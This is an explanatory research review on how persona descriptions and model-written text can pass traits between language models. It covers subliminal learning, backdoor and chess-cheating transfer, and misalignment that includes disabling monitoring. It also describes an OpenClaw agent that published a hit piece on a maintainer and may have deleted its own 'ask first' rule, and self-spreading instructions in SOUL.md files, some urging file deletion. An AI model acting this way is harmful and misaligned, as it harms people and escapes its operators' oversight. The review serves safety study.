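There is good evidence that models infer unstated traits, and that some models extend openly bad behaviour to new subjects. The evidence that a harmless description can lead to a harmful character is much weaker. Little of the work reviewed here shows this, apart from the training experiments with carefully chosen facts, and the strongest current models mostly resisted even harmful examples.

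None of these studies tested whether ordinary personas written by a model lead to harmful behaviour that the text does not mention. Zhou and colleagues used ordinary descriptions but measured opinions and choices, while Liu, Wang and colleagues measured misalignment but used descriptions at the two extremes. The effect of a real profile's length is also uncertain. Many small hints might add up, as the details of Hitler's biography did in training, or each might be diluted by the rest, as single traits were in Zhou and colleagues' long profiles. It is still unknown whether a reviewer described only as blunt and careful is more likely than a gentle one to hide her own mistakes.

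## Can a model's traits pass through text that does not mention them?

A careful reader might spot the hints in a description that implies a bad character, but a writer model could also influence a persona in ways that no reader would spot. Suppose the model that wrote the code reviewer's profile tends to give way when users argue with it. Even if the profile never mentions this, the tendency may have influenced some of the writer model's word choices, and the performing model might then pick it up from the text.

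Researchers have repeatedly made something like this happen by training one model on another's output. It is much less clear whether it happens when a model only reads the text, as it reads a persona prompt.

### A love of owls, passed on in numbers

Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual procedure:

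1. Researchers give a model, the teacher, a system prompt saying that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. The researchers take a fresh copy of the same model, the student, and fine-tune it on about 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student never sees the sentence about the animal.
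5. They ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in the original study, students of a teacher model that favored owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. Teachers that researchers had made broadly misaligned also passed on their misalignment, even after a filter removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

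As an invented example of how numbers could carry a preference, suppose the teacher normally uses each three-digit number about once in 1,000, but a preference for owls makes it use 417 one and a half times as often. Nobody could notice this in a list of ten numbers, but 10,000 such lists contain 100,000 numbers, so 417 would appear about 150 times instead of the usual 100, which varies by only about 10 by chance. Fine-tuning adjusts the student's weights to reproduce patterns like this, and the same weights affect what the student writes about owls.

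Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much of the signal lies in these frequencies. They replaced every number in the lists with one drawn at random according to how often the teacher used each number, which removed any information in the order. In small Pythia models, the randomized lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect. In OLMo models they kept only 5% to 36%, so most of the signal there must lie in something else, such as which numbers follow which.

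### Why the two models usually need the same base

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's text moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the text is about. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) restates this theorem.

A simplified version of the argument is short. Let δ be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let J record how much each output changes when each weight changes. The two models' outputs then differ by about Jδ. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the direction of the teacher is

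δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖².

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never leads away from the teacher. If the student has a different base, its J differs from the teacher's, and the overlap can have either sign. The argument strictly applies only to a teacher whose trait is in its weights. If the teacher's preference for owls comes from a system prompt, its weights are the same as the student's, and the theorem is more of an analogy.

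The effect is weaker, but does not always disappear, when the teacher and student have different base models. Tang and colleagues trained many Pythia students with varied settings and compared them with controls whose teachers had no preference. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students named the teacher's preferred animal more readily than any control did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and were trained on their data in a different order, 19% of the students did so, with a median gain of 0.8 points. If the same holds for persona descriptions, the risk is greatest when a user asks a chatbot to invent a character and then has the same chatbot play it.

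### From numbers to ordinary prose

Because a persona description is prose, the closest experiment is by Gisler and colleagues, who had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 1,000 plain sentences on subjects such as microscopes. GPT-4.1 nano, given a system prompt about loving a particular animal, then paraphrased each sentence about 15 times under strict instructions to keep the meaning. A second model rejected unfaithful paraphrases, and a keyword filter removed any that mentioned the animal or things associated with it.

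The researchers trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on 10,000 of the paraphrases and compared it with a copy that had learned from a teacher with no assigned preference. The student chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than the comparison copy when its teacher was assigned a preference for dolphins, and eagles 11.1 points more often when the assigned preference was for eagles. The gains for elephants and wolves were below 3 points, and the gain for owls was not statistically significant. When the teacher with the dolphin preference paraphrased sentences that attacked dolphins, its student still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often.

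The teacher in this study could choose only the wording. A writer model that invents a persona also chooses the content, so it has more room to leave traces of its own traits. But each student was trained on ten passes through 10,000 paraphrases, whereas a model performing a persona reads one profile without any change to its weights.

Some transfer through prose may depend on hints that a better filter would catch. In phantom transfer, a teacher model told to favour something, such as the United Kingdom, answers everyday requests, and a filter removes the answers that reveal the preference. A student model trained on the remaining answers still picks up the preference, even when it comes from a different model family. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) notes that none of the defences in the original work reliably detected the bias. According to *Regularization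 Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), later researchers did find readable traces of the preference in such data. If those traces explain the transfer between families, phantom transfer works more through faint hints in what the text says than through a hidden signal.

### The dispute over LoRA

Most of these experiments use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W₀, the corrected matrix is

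W = W₀ + (α ÷ r) × BA,

where B and A are long, thin matrices, r is their width, called the rank, and α sets the strength of the correction. Fully fine-tuning a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers changes nearly 17 million of them, while a LoRA correction of rank 1 has only 8,192 numbers to adjust.

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artifact of low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA). In Qwen2.5-7B, a love of cats transferred most strongly at rank 8 and a love of eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened at higher and lower ranks and vanished with full fine-tuning.

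In November 2026, Feng and colleagues showed that the peak at middle ranks came from the training settings. When they tuned the size of the training steps for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and weakened steadily as the rank increased. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Other restrictions on how far the weights could move also strengthened the effect, as did adding more distinct lists. Feng and colleagues suggest that these restrictions favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference may be the simplest way to reproduce thousands of slightly odd lists.

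Full fine-tuning can also pass on a trait, as Tang and colleagues saw in a small Pythia model. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), fully fine-tuned students of a cat-loving teacher generated pictures of cats more often than the original model did. So the word "artifact" now looks too strong, although full fine-tuning seems to need far more data.

Nief and colleagues' evidence that the effect is fragile has held up better. They trained a Qwen student on lists from a teacher model that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that told the student it was ChatGPT. At rank 8, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with that system prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt, and 0.9% with Qwen's usual system prompt. Results also vary between models. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), a teacher with a preference in its prompt had a meaningful effect on only one of four models.

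A persona prompt usually replaces the default system prompt, so it could hide or bring out a trait that a model picked up in training. Su and colleagues' dormant characters behaved similarly.

### Other traits, skills and misalignment

A student can also end up with a trait its teacher never had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students on data from teachers with one of 30 favourite colours, cities or animals, and checked all 30 possible answers each time. They measured the average of

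log(probability after training ÷ probability before training).

A teacher whose favourite was emerald raised this measure more for green than for emerald. In 75.3% of 900 cases, the measure rose more for some other answer than for the teacher's favourite.

That figure is less bad than it sounds, because another answer would gain the most 96.7% of the time if all 30 had an equal chance. The teacher's favourite therefore came first far more often than chance. The measure also treats a rise from 0.1% to 0.4% the same as a rise from 10% to 40%. Still, the gains went mostly to similar answers, so a test for only the teacher's exact trait could miss a similar one.

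Egan and colleagues can look for a transferred trait without knowing what it is. They train copies of a model on several unrelated tasks written by the same teacher, then look for a similar change in the weights of every copy. This method doesn't work for a persona prompt, which doesn't change any weights.

More complicated behaviour can pass through unrelated data too. In Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Owls*, a teacher that was good at counting letters answered 11,000 everyday requests, and training on those answers raised its student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another teacher had a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. It answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on number lists from this teacher, its student answered in French 23.5% of the time when the prompt contained a woman's name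 and never when it contained a man's. A third teacher cheated at a computer chess game that it could not win fairly. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model.

In the backdoor and chess experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens at each point, which contain much more information than the text alone. In another experiment, where the skill was predicting the outputs of a small random network, students learned part of the skill from these probabilities but none of it from plain text. A persona description is plain text, so the letter-counting result is the most relevant of the four.

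Of these studies, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, used the most persona-like text. The researchers made GPT-4.1 broadly misaligned by training it on unpopular aesthetic preferences, which raised its average score on four misalignment tests from 0.03 to 0.49. They then asked this model questions about itself and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on its answers. The fresh copy became slightly more misaligned overall than the model that wrote the answers. The difference came from two tests of whether a model would disable its monitoring or frame a colleague. Training on the original GPT-4.1's descriptions of itself had no similar effect.

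This result is worrying for anyone who trains a model on generated character profiles, because a model's description of itself is close to a persona description. However, Tagade and colleagues do not describe filtering the answers for signs of misalignment, and they note that the answers differed from the original model's and were generally inconsistent. The misalignment may have been visible in the text, in which case the transfer was not subliminal.

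### Do the traces matter to a model that only reads?

A teacher model's text can contain evidence of its prompt even when a student model fails to learn from it. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) prove that, under idealised conditions, the teacher's actual system prompt makes its text more probable than any other prompt does. They also searched for readable prompts that made number lists from animal-loving teachers more probable. In 18 of 20 attempts, the prompt they recovered named the right animal. The method also worked on lists from which the student had learned nothing.

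That search took 10,000 lists and a lot of computation. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 mini look at example lists and propose prompts over many rounds, with a score for each proposal. It never named the animal in 20 attempts. A different model had written the lists, so this does not quite test whether a model can read its own kind of text. Still, the result suggests that a text can contain a trace that a reader can make little use of.

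Two studies of prompts come closer to the situation of a model performing a character. In *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026), six copies of Qwen2.5-7B passed messages along a chain. The researchers prompted the first agent to favour a particular three-digit number and to spread that preference. They had picked numbers that happen to make this model more likely to name a certain animal, such as a lion. The agents almost never mentioned the animal, and the researchers discarded the few conversations in which they did. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), by contrast, the agents openly persuade one another of ideas.

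After the conversation, each agent named its favourite animal. The first agent named lions about 20 times as often, on average, after talk of one of the chosen numbers as after talk of a random number. The ratio was about 6 for the second agent and about 2 for the last. For elephants, the first agent's ratio was only 1.5. By the end of the chain, the difference between chosen and random numbers was statistically significant for 3 of the 10 animals.

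These multiples start from a very low base. The strongest number raised the first agent's rate for lions to 1,386 times its usual level. No rate can exceed 100%, so the usual level must have been below 0.08%. The last agent's rate after the same number was 9.4 times the usual level, so it still named a lion in fewer than 1% of its answers.

The effect on truthfulness was small. In a chain of three agents, the researchers compared numbers that lower Qwen's score on TruthfulQA with numbers that raise it. The average gap was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. The third agent scored about 74% with either kind of number, while a model with a neutral prompt and no conversation scored 78.7%. The long exchange about numbers therefore lowered the score far more than the hidden association did. An openly misaligned system prompt lowered it to 63.4%.

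Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, found much larger effects. They placed irrelevant text before a question with two possible answers and varied details of the text, such as which animals a list contained or how a story was worded. Most details had only a weak effect on the answer, but the effects roughly added up, and the researchers searched for combinations that all favored the same answer. In one example, six sentences about a walk came before a question about whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones. Qwen3-8B answered yes 6% of the time with the original sentences and 99.9% after the researchers reworded them.

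Newer models that reason before answering were also susceptible. The table gives the two most extreme results for each.

| Model | What varied | Answer measured | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Animals in a list | Says it is conscious | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Animals in a list | Prefers 5 to 7 | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Typos in a story | Accepts one harm to prevent five | 31% | 87% |
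| GPT-5.6 Sol | Themes of an essay collection | Rejects one harm to prevent five | 8% | 76% |

The researchers chose questions these models had no settled answer to, so the table doesn't show that irrelevant text can change every answer. Some of the text was also more relevant than it looks. The list that made Qwen2.5-32B accept the harm included wasps, rats, vipers and vultures, and the list that made it refuse included penguins and red pandas. But typos and faithful rewordings have no such obvious connotations. The combinations often shifted other models' answers in the same direction, most reliably when they were lists of animals, so this effect does not depend on a shared base model.

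### From a search to a writer model

A writer model does not search for combinations of wording, so their total effect is usually much smaller than if it did. Suppose a text contains 20 choices of wording, and each moves the log odds of a "yes" answer up or down by 0.5. If all 20 are selected to favour "yes", the total is 10, which turns an even chance into near certainty. If nobody selects them, most of them cancel out, and the total is typically about 2 in either direction (0.5 × √20 ≈ 2.2).

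Now suppose that the writer model has a hidden trait, and that the trait makes each choice push the reader towards yes 55% of the time. The average total is

20 × 0.5 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 1,

which is smaller than the accidental variation between one text and the next. In a long profile with 500 such choices, the average push would be 25 and the accidental variation about 11, so the trait would dominate if every choice kept its full effect. It probably wouldn't. Openly stated traits kept only 2% to 10% of their effect in Zhou and colleagues' long profiles, and the same loss would reduce the push to between 0.5 and 2.5.

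Nobody has measured the 55%, and the true figure could be 50.1%, in which case the writer's trait would hardly matter in a profile of realistic length. It is also unclear whether wording favoured by a writer with some trait would push a reader towards that trait. Fine-tuning creates such a link by training the student to imitate the teacher's text, but a model playing a character has to imitate the character described, not the profile's author.

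Only two studies in this section, by Weckbecker and colleagues and by Boix-Adsera and Tessler, bear directly on persona prompts, and both are about wording in general. They give good reason to expect that two faithful versions of the same profile will sometimes lead to different answers. They don't show that a model's own traits pass through a profile it writes, because people chose the hidden influence in both studies. The results on number lists, paraphrases, backdoors and self-descriptions involve the writer model's traits, but they apply to a persona only if someone later trains a model on the profile or on conversations with the character.

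An experiment to close the gap would need fairly few resources. Researchers could take 200 persona descriptions and have two copies of a model paraphrase them, one with a system prompt that makes it give way to users and one without. They would then filter the paraphrases as Gisler and colleagues did, put each one in a fresh copy's system prompt, and count how often the character gives way in an argument. If the usual rate is about 20%, detecting a difference of 2 percentage points would take roughly 6,300 answers for each version, or somewhat more because answers from the same description are related.

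Two additions would make the result easier to interpret. Training a student on the same paraphrases would show whether the paraphrases carry the trait at all. If they don't, a null result means little. Repeating the test with a performing model from another family would help distinguish a signal that depends on a shared base model from hints that any model can read. If the paraphrases changed a trained student but did not change a model that only read them, users of model-written personas could mostly stop worrying about this route and concentrate on what the description says and implies.

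## What happens when an agent keeps and edits its own persona file?

An agent that can rewrite its own persona file both writes the persona and performs it, and it can make changes that nobody requested or approved.

The best-known system of this kind is OpenClaw, open-source software released in November 2025. People run it on their own computers, where it connects a language model to their files, email, calendars and online accounts. Much of the concern about agents editing their own personas stems from a case in February 2026, when an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer programmer.

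### What the agent reads

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, describe how these agents run:

1. The program waits for an event, such as a message from the user or a timer going off.
2. It builds a system prompt from the agent's identity files, stored memories and descriptions of its tools.
3. The model replies. If the reply calls for a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and runs the model again.
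4. When the model has finished, the program sends its answer to the user.

After installation, the agent asks its user a few questions about what its name and manner should be, a step called hatching, and the answers go into plain text files. SOUL.md holds the persona, and AGENTS.md holds working rules. By default, the agent reads SOUL.md at the start of each session, then a file about the user, then its own notes from that day and the day before.

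OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* is less than a page long. It opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Next come instructions to have opinions, look things up before asking questions, and respect the user's private life. The last part is about the agent's files: "Read them. Update them. They're how you persist." The agent may revise SOUL.md as it learns who it is, and should tell the user when it does. This relies on the model that makes the edits to report them. Pirch and colleagues point out that such files only guide the model and cannot enforce anything.

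Users can also order a rewrite. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* includes a prompt to paste into the chat, which has the agent rewrite its file with stronger opinions, shorter answers and some swearing. It also has the agent delete every rule that sounds corporate. The user chooses these changes, but the model decides which rules sound corporate. (The guide advises against putting a life story in the file, which would rule out the code reviewer's fishing town.)

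A persona file can also stay in use after a user switches to different software. Nous Research's *OpenClaw Migration* describes a tool that copies SOUL.md into another agent system. The same file could produce a somewhat different character there, since persona effects mostly failed to carry over between models in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

### From behaviour to description and back

Suppose the blunt, careful code reviewer runs as an agent with its own SOUL.md. It rejects a change, the author objects, and the reviewer turns out to be right. That evening it adds "Hold your ground when you are right" to its file. The next day it argues for longer, which leads to more quarrels, and it adds that people resent honest criticism. Each edit fairly summarizes what just happened, but after a few weeks the file describes a much more combative reviewer than the team asked for.

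The edits could also make the character blander. As a rough model, let d be the distance between the described character and the default assistant persona, and suppose that each rewrite multiplies this distance by k. After n rewrites,

dₙ = d₀ × kⁿ.

After 20 rewrites, 12% of the original distance remains if k is 0.9, while the distance grows almost sevenfold if k is 1.1. If k is exactly 1 and each rewrite also adds a small random change, the character drifts randomly, and the typical size of the drift grows with the square root of the number of rewrites.

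k probably depends on the model, the file and the agent's surroundings. Characters tend to slide back towards a generic helpful voice in long conversations, which suggests a k below 1. But Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tend to adopt a policy they have just described, and an agent that rereads its edits every session is constantly reminded of them.

### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

The first half of the loop, in which the description shapes behaviour, is easier to test. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network where agents post and comment while people watch. Each agent ran for about 400 sessions. One agent had the default files. Four others differed from it only in SOUL.md, four only in the underlying model, and four only in AGENTS.md.

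The table shows the results for SOUL.md. All five agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last two columns give question marks and phrases of disagreement, such as "however" and "I disagree", per 100 sentences.

| Persona | Words per post or comment | Questions | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 9.3 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Mirror | 84.3 | 4.8 | 7.7 |
| Default | 91.9 | 7.8 | 10.8 |
| Contrarian | 122.1 | 23.4 | 32.7 |
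| Explainer | 261.5 | 6.2 | 10.6 |

Changing the model had a smaller effect on length, with averages from 95.6 words for GPT-5.4 to 215.9 for Claude Opus 4.7. Changing AGENTS.md had an even smaller effect, with averages between 66.2 and 93.2 words.

The persona files nearly dictated these results. Oracle's file includes "One precise sentence beats a paragraph" and forbids questions, while Explainer's calls for complete answers with headings or numbered steps. The prompt that started each session also told these agents to engage "per your SOUL.md personality". Each condition had only one agent, so we can't tell how much two agents with the same file would have differed. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can follow clear style instructions among thousands of other agents, but not that a persona file influences its values as strongly. Wilson and colleagues averaged their figures over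 the whole week, which could also hide drift.

Even plain instructions sometimes failed. An agent called Ghost had rules in AGENTS.md to keep its answers short and to think carefully before joining new communities. But it wrote slightly longer posts than Maverick, an agent with full freedom, and was active in 11 communities, more than any other agent in the study. Ghost had no memory between sessions, and Wilson and colleagues suggest that this kept it from settling into one community, but the result could equally be due to chance.

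Wilson and colleagues did not let any of the agents edit SOUL.md, because they wanted to prevent the kind of drift that they believed had happened to MJ Rathbun. Their study therefore tests the effect of a persona file, but not the effect of letting an agent edit its own file, which they propose as a future experiment.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, MJ Rathbun's account submitted a change that would make some of matplotlib's code slightly faster. According to Willison (2026), the change responded to a task labelled "Good first issue". Longterm Wiki dates the submission to 10 February and reports that the agent's own tests showed a 36% speedup. Shambaugh closed the request because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software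 engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*.

The agent replied with a link to a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog. The post accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping and claimed that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" (quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*). The agent later published an apology, but the attack stayed online and the agent went on submitting code to other projects.

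The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". Shambaugh published the operator's account and the agent's SOUL.md in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine and used models from several providers in turn. The operator mostly sent it messages of five to ten words, and when it reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

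The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but a "not" is probably missing. After the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally. The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator did not explain why.

Shambaugh considers it 75% likely that the agent wrote the post on its own, 20% likely that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% likely that a person was pretending to be an agent. A human impostor remains possible, since an early study estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. The best evidence for autonomy is the account's activity record. Shambaugh found that the account worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack 8 hours in. No person keeps that up, but the operator could have sent an instruction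 at any point, and no public log shows what messages the agent received.

### Who wrote Rathbun's SOUL.md?

The file is short and written in plain English, with none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. Some of its lines match text OpenClaw has published.

| Line in the file | Closest match | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| "Each session, you wake up fresh." | The template, word for word | Default text |
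| "Brevity is mandatory." | The guide's rewriting prompt, word for word | That prompt or a copy of it |
| "Charm over cruelty, but no sugarcoating." | The same prompt, almost word for word | That prompt or a copy of it |
| "Your a scientific programming God!" | None | Probably the operator |
| "Always support the USA 1st ammendment" | None | Probably the operator |
| "Don't stand down." | None | Unknown |

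Shambaugh attributes the misspelled lines to a person because they sound distinctly human. Many of the others resemble AI writing, which he counts as evidence that the agent edited the file itself. OpenClaw's rewriting prompt could explain several of these lines more simply, since the operator may have pasted it into the chat and the agent followed it. The guide is undated, so it may not have included the prompt in February. But the guide corrects a file name that had turned into a web address, which suggests that the prompt had already circulated elsewhere.

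The operator could not say when "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech entered the file, or when they last changed. The agent had spent time on Moltbook early on and may have picked up ideas there. In Shambaugh's copy of the file, "Don't stand down" and the sentences after it have curly apostrophes, while every other line has straight ones. Shambaugh had noticed that the operator's statement also has curly apostrophes, while the agent's blog posts have straight ones. A person may have pasted in the line from a word processor, although copying can also change apostrophes.

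The agent's own account doesn't settle who wrote the file. In a later blog post it said, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." An agent that relies on files for its memory would have no way of knowing unless it had kept a record.

One version of OpenClaw's template includes the rule "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." Rathbun's file lacks this rule, and the omission may matter as much as what the file contains. The file forbids leaking private information and being "an asshole", then adds, "Everything else is fair game." The rewriting prompt instructs the agent to delete anything that could appear in an employee handbook, and a rule about asking first fits that description well. If the operator used the prompt, the agent may have removed a safeguard while carrying out a request about tone. The operator could also have deleted the rule by hand.

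### Did the file cause the attack?

A reader who knew only the persona file could have predicted rude comments more confidently than a researched attack on a named person. In the file, the agent was described as a god of programming that believed in calling things out, with orders not to let humans "bully or intimidate" it. Such an agent might well respond to a rejection with a public denunciation, so people understandably blame the file. But its instructions also included choosing charm over cruelty, and its "Only Real Rule" was against behaving badly.

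The operator's other instructions also contributed. The operator told the agent to post often on its blog and repeatedly messaged it to answer people without checking first. These instructions would probably have overridden a rule about asking first, even if SOUL.md had still contained one. The agent also switched between several models, and the operator's account doesn't identify which one wrote the post.

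To say how far the file was responsible, one would need to know how often agents attack people with and without it. If the rate is p₁ with Rathbun's file and p₀ with the default one, the share of attacks under Rathbun's file that would not have happened under the default is

(p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁.

If 10 in 10,000 rejections led to an attack with Rathbun's file and 1 in 10,000 did with the default, the file would account for 90% of the attacks. If the default rate were 8 in 10,000, the file would account for only 20%. A single case isn't enough to estimate either rate, so we can't tell how much the file contributed.

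Researchers could estimate both by replaying the rejection many times in a closed environment, using Rathbun's file, the default file, and versions of Rathbun's file with one line removed or the rule about asking restored. If an attack happens once in 1,000 runs, they would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The file probably made a hostile reply more likely, but the evidence that the agent became hostile by editing it is much weaker. Shambaugh gives a combined 75% to two possibilities, that the operator wrote a combative file and that the agent gradually made it combative, without giving separate odds for each. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between, and that the operator wrote several lines and the agent added or changed others. Wilson and colleagues go further than Shambaugh and cite the case as a documented example of personality drift.

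A dated history of the file would show when each line appeared, and probably who added it. Shambaugh asked for this history before the operator came forward, but only the final version is public. OpenClaw's guide recommends keeping old versions of SOUL.md, which is wise for anyone who lets an agent edit its persona.

### Personas that spread

A persona file can also pick up ideas from other agents or from people, and outsiders can sometimes alter one without the operator noticing. Adele Lopez's 2025 essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes chatbot personas that seemed to spread through their users. People posted texts written by their chatbots, some of them meant to bring out a similar character in other people's chatbots. Cases like these can show that such spreading happens, but not how often, or how much of it was the users' own idea.

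*Mind Viruses* gives better evidence about agents. The researchers added text to one agent's SOUL.md that promoted an idea or action and included a request to pass it on. That agent exchanged messages with a second agent. Then a program erased the conversation and left only the files. If the second agent had saved the idea along with instructions to spread it, it exchanged messages with a third, and so on for up to ten steps. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI, and the actions ranged from advertising a cryptocurrency to deleting files.

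In the experiments on actions, 88% of the agents that took up the text saved it in SOUL.md. These agents passed it on in 55% of their meetings, compared with 17% for agents that saved it in another file. The text can keep spreading if each agent that holds it meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of passing it on in one meeting. Each agent would therefore need at least two meetings at 55%, or six at 17%.

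The difference arose largely because agents that stored the text elsewhere often didn't mention it at all. SOUL.md is part of the system prompt at the start of every session, while an agent may not open its other files or may dismiss what it finds there. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the agents chose where to save the text, and those that put it in SOUL.md may have found it more convincing to begin with.

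Many of the ideas changed as they spread. A call for AI rights became a general promise to treat other minds as real, and a message about American dominance became a note about the computers the agents ran on. Agents often avoided overwriting the default SOUL.md, so the new idea blended with the file's existing description of a helpful assistant. This is some evidence that repeated rewriting can weaken a persona, as it does when k is below 1. Texts with instructions to copy them word for word changed much less.

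Another model, Kimi K2.5, had written the texts and improved them over many rounds. Whatever the idea was, it often added unrequested themes of resonance, consciousness and networks of "nodes". These themes were about as common in its first drafts as in the most successful texts, so they came mainly from the writer model's tendencies rather than from selection. Yet removing them made harmful texts spread less well on average. A writer model's unrequested additions can therefore affect how the agents that read them behave.

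When the researchers added a paragraph to SOUL.md warning about self-spreading patterns of thought, the texts stopped spreading, and further rounds of improvement did not overcome the warning. Some of the warned agents persuaded others to clean up their files. A vivid personality did not give the same protection, and an agent playing a pirate agreed to pass on the text in pirate dialect. Agents with an empty SOUL.md were more susceptible than those with the default one.

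Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on any of the action texts, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers also looked at real activity on Moltbook and found several attempts to spread ideas this way, but none was very successful. The danger looks modest for now, especially since it took a deliberate search to produce the texts that did spread.

### Restating traits

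Contact with other models can change how a model describes itself, even without any attempt to spread an idea. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had models play more than 3,500 three-player games in which each player could cooperate or exploit the others. Each game had five rounds, and the players talked before every decision. In the mixed games, one player had a neutral persona, one a benevolent one and one a malicious one. The neutral player answered yes-or-no questions about 12 traits before and after each game.

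Chang and colleagues compared two ways of keeping the neutral player stable. The first repeated the player's system prompt before every reply. The second also added statements of traits the model had shown strongly before the game, such as "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect." The table shows how trait scores, which run from 0 to 1, changed during the mixed games.

| Model and trait | No reminder | System prompt repeated | Prompt and traits repeated |
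|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, agreeableness | −0.32 | −0.46 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Machiavellianism | +0.36 | +0.45 | +0.04 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, agreeableness | −0.15 | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, Machiavellianism | +0.25 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, Machiavellianism | −0.08 | +0.07 | −0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Machiavellianism | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Adding the trait statements worked better than repeating the system prompt alone in 33 of 40 cases, across all the models and the ten traits that were clearly social or antisocial. Repeating the prompt alone often made things worse. Chang and colleagues explain that the system prompt doesn't mention the kindness a model shows by default, so repeating it does nothing to preserve that kindness. The wording probably matters too, because the prompt began with "You are a competitive game player" and each repetition reminded the model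 to compete.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. The trait statements came from the same set of questions the researchers used for scoring, so a model could improve its score by agreeing with a statement it had just read. The answers are also self-descriptions, which often predict behaviour poorly. The method did not harm the players' results, since with three of the four models they won more often than players who only had their system prompt repeated.

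It is still reasonable to try restating traits in a long session, since simple reminders also helped in Yang and colleagues' tests. It helps to name the traits that matter, including those the persona prompt only implies. For the code reviewer, that could mean repeating that she is patient with beginners as well as blunt and careful.

An agent with a persona file already gets a reminder of its character each time it reads the file. If it has edited the file, the reminder is of the edited character, including any line about holding its ground. An operator who wants to preserve the original persona should therefore take the reminders from a copy the agent cannot change.

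## How can a model-written persona be tested before it is used?

There is no standard test for model-written personas, but a team can assemble a reasonable one from methods that researchers already use. The procedure below has four steps. The first needs only careful reading, while the other three need hundreds or thousands of answers from the performing model and a human or automated judge to assess them.

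### Trace every fact to the request

The software team starts from the exact words of its request, "a code reviewer who is blunt but careful", and marks each claim in the profile as requested, implied or added. It marks claims rather than whole sentences because a sentence like "She is 52 and has worked in software for 25 years" makes two claims. Jun and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split their character profiles into separate facts, about 148 for a profile of roughly 590 words. A person can mark that many in a morning.

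A model can split the persona into separate traits, but the people who requested it should mark whether each trait was implied by their request. If the writer model added distrust because it associates distrust with bluntness, it would probably mark distrust as implied.

The team should also check that everything in the request appears in the profile, because a writer model can drop things as well as add them. MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md lacked the rule about asking before acting, and nobody could have found the omission by checking only the lines that were there.

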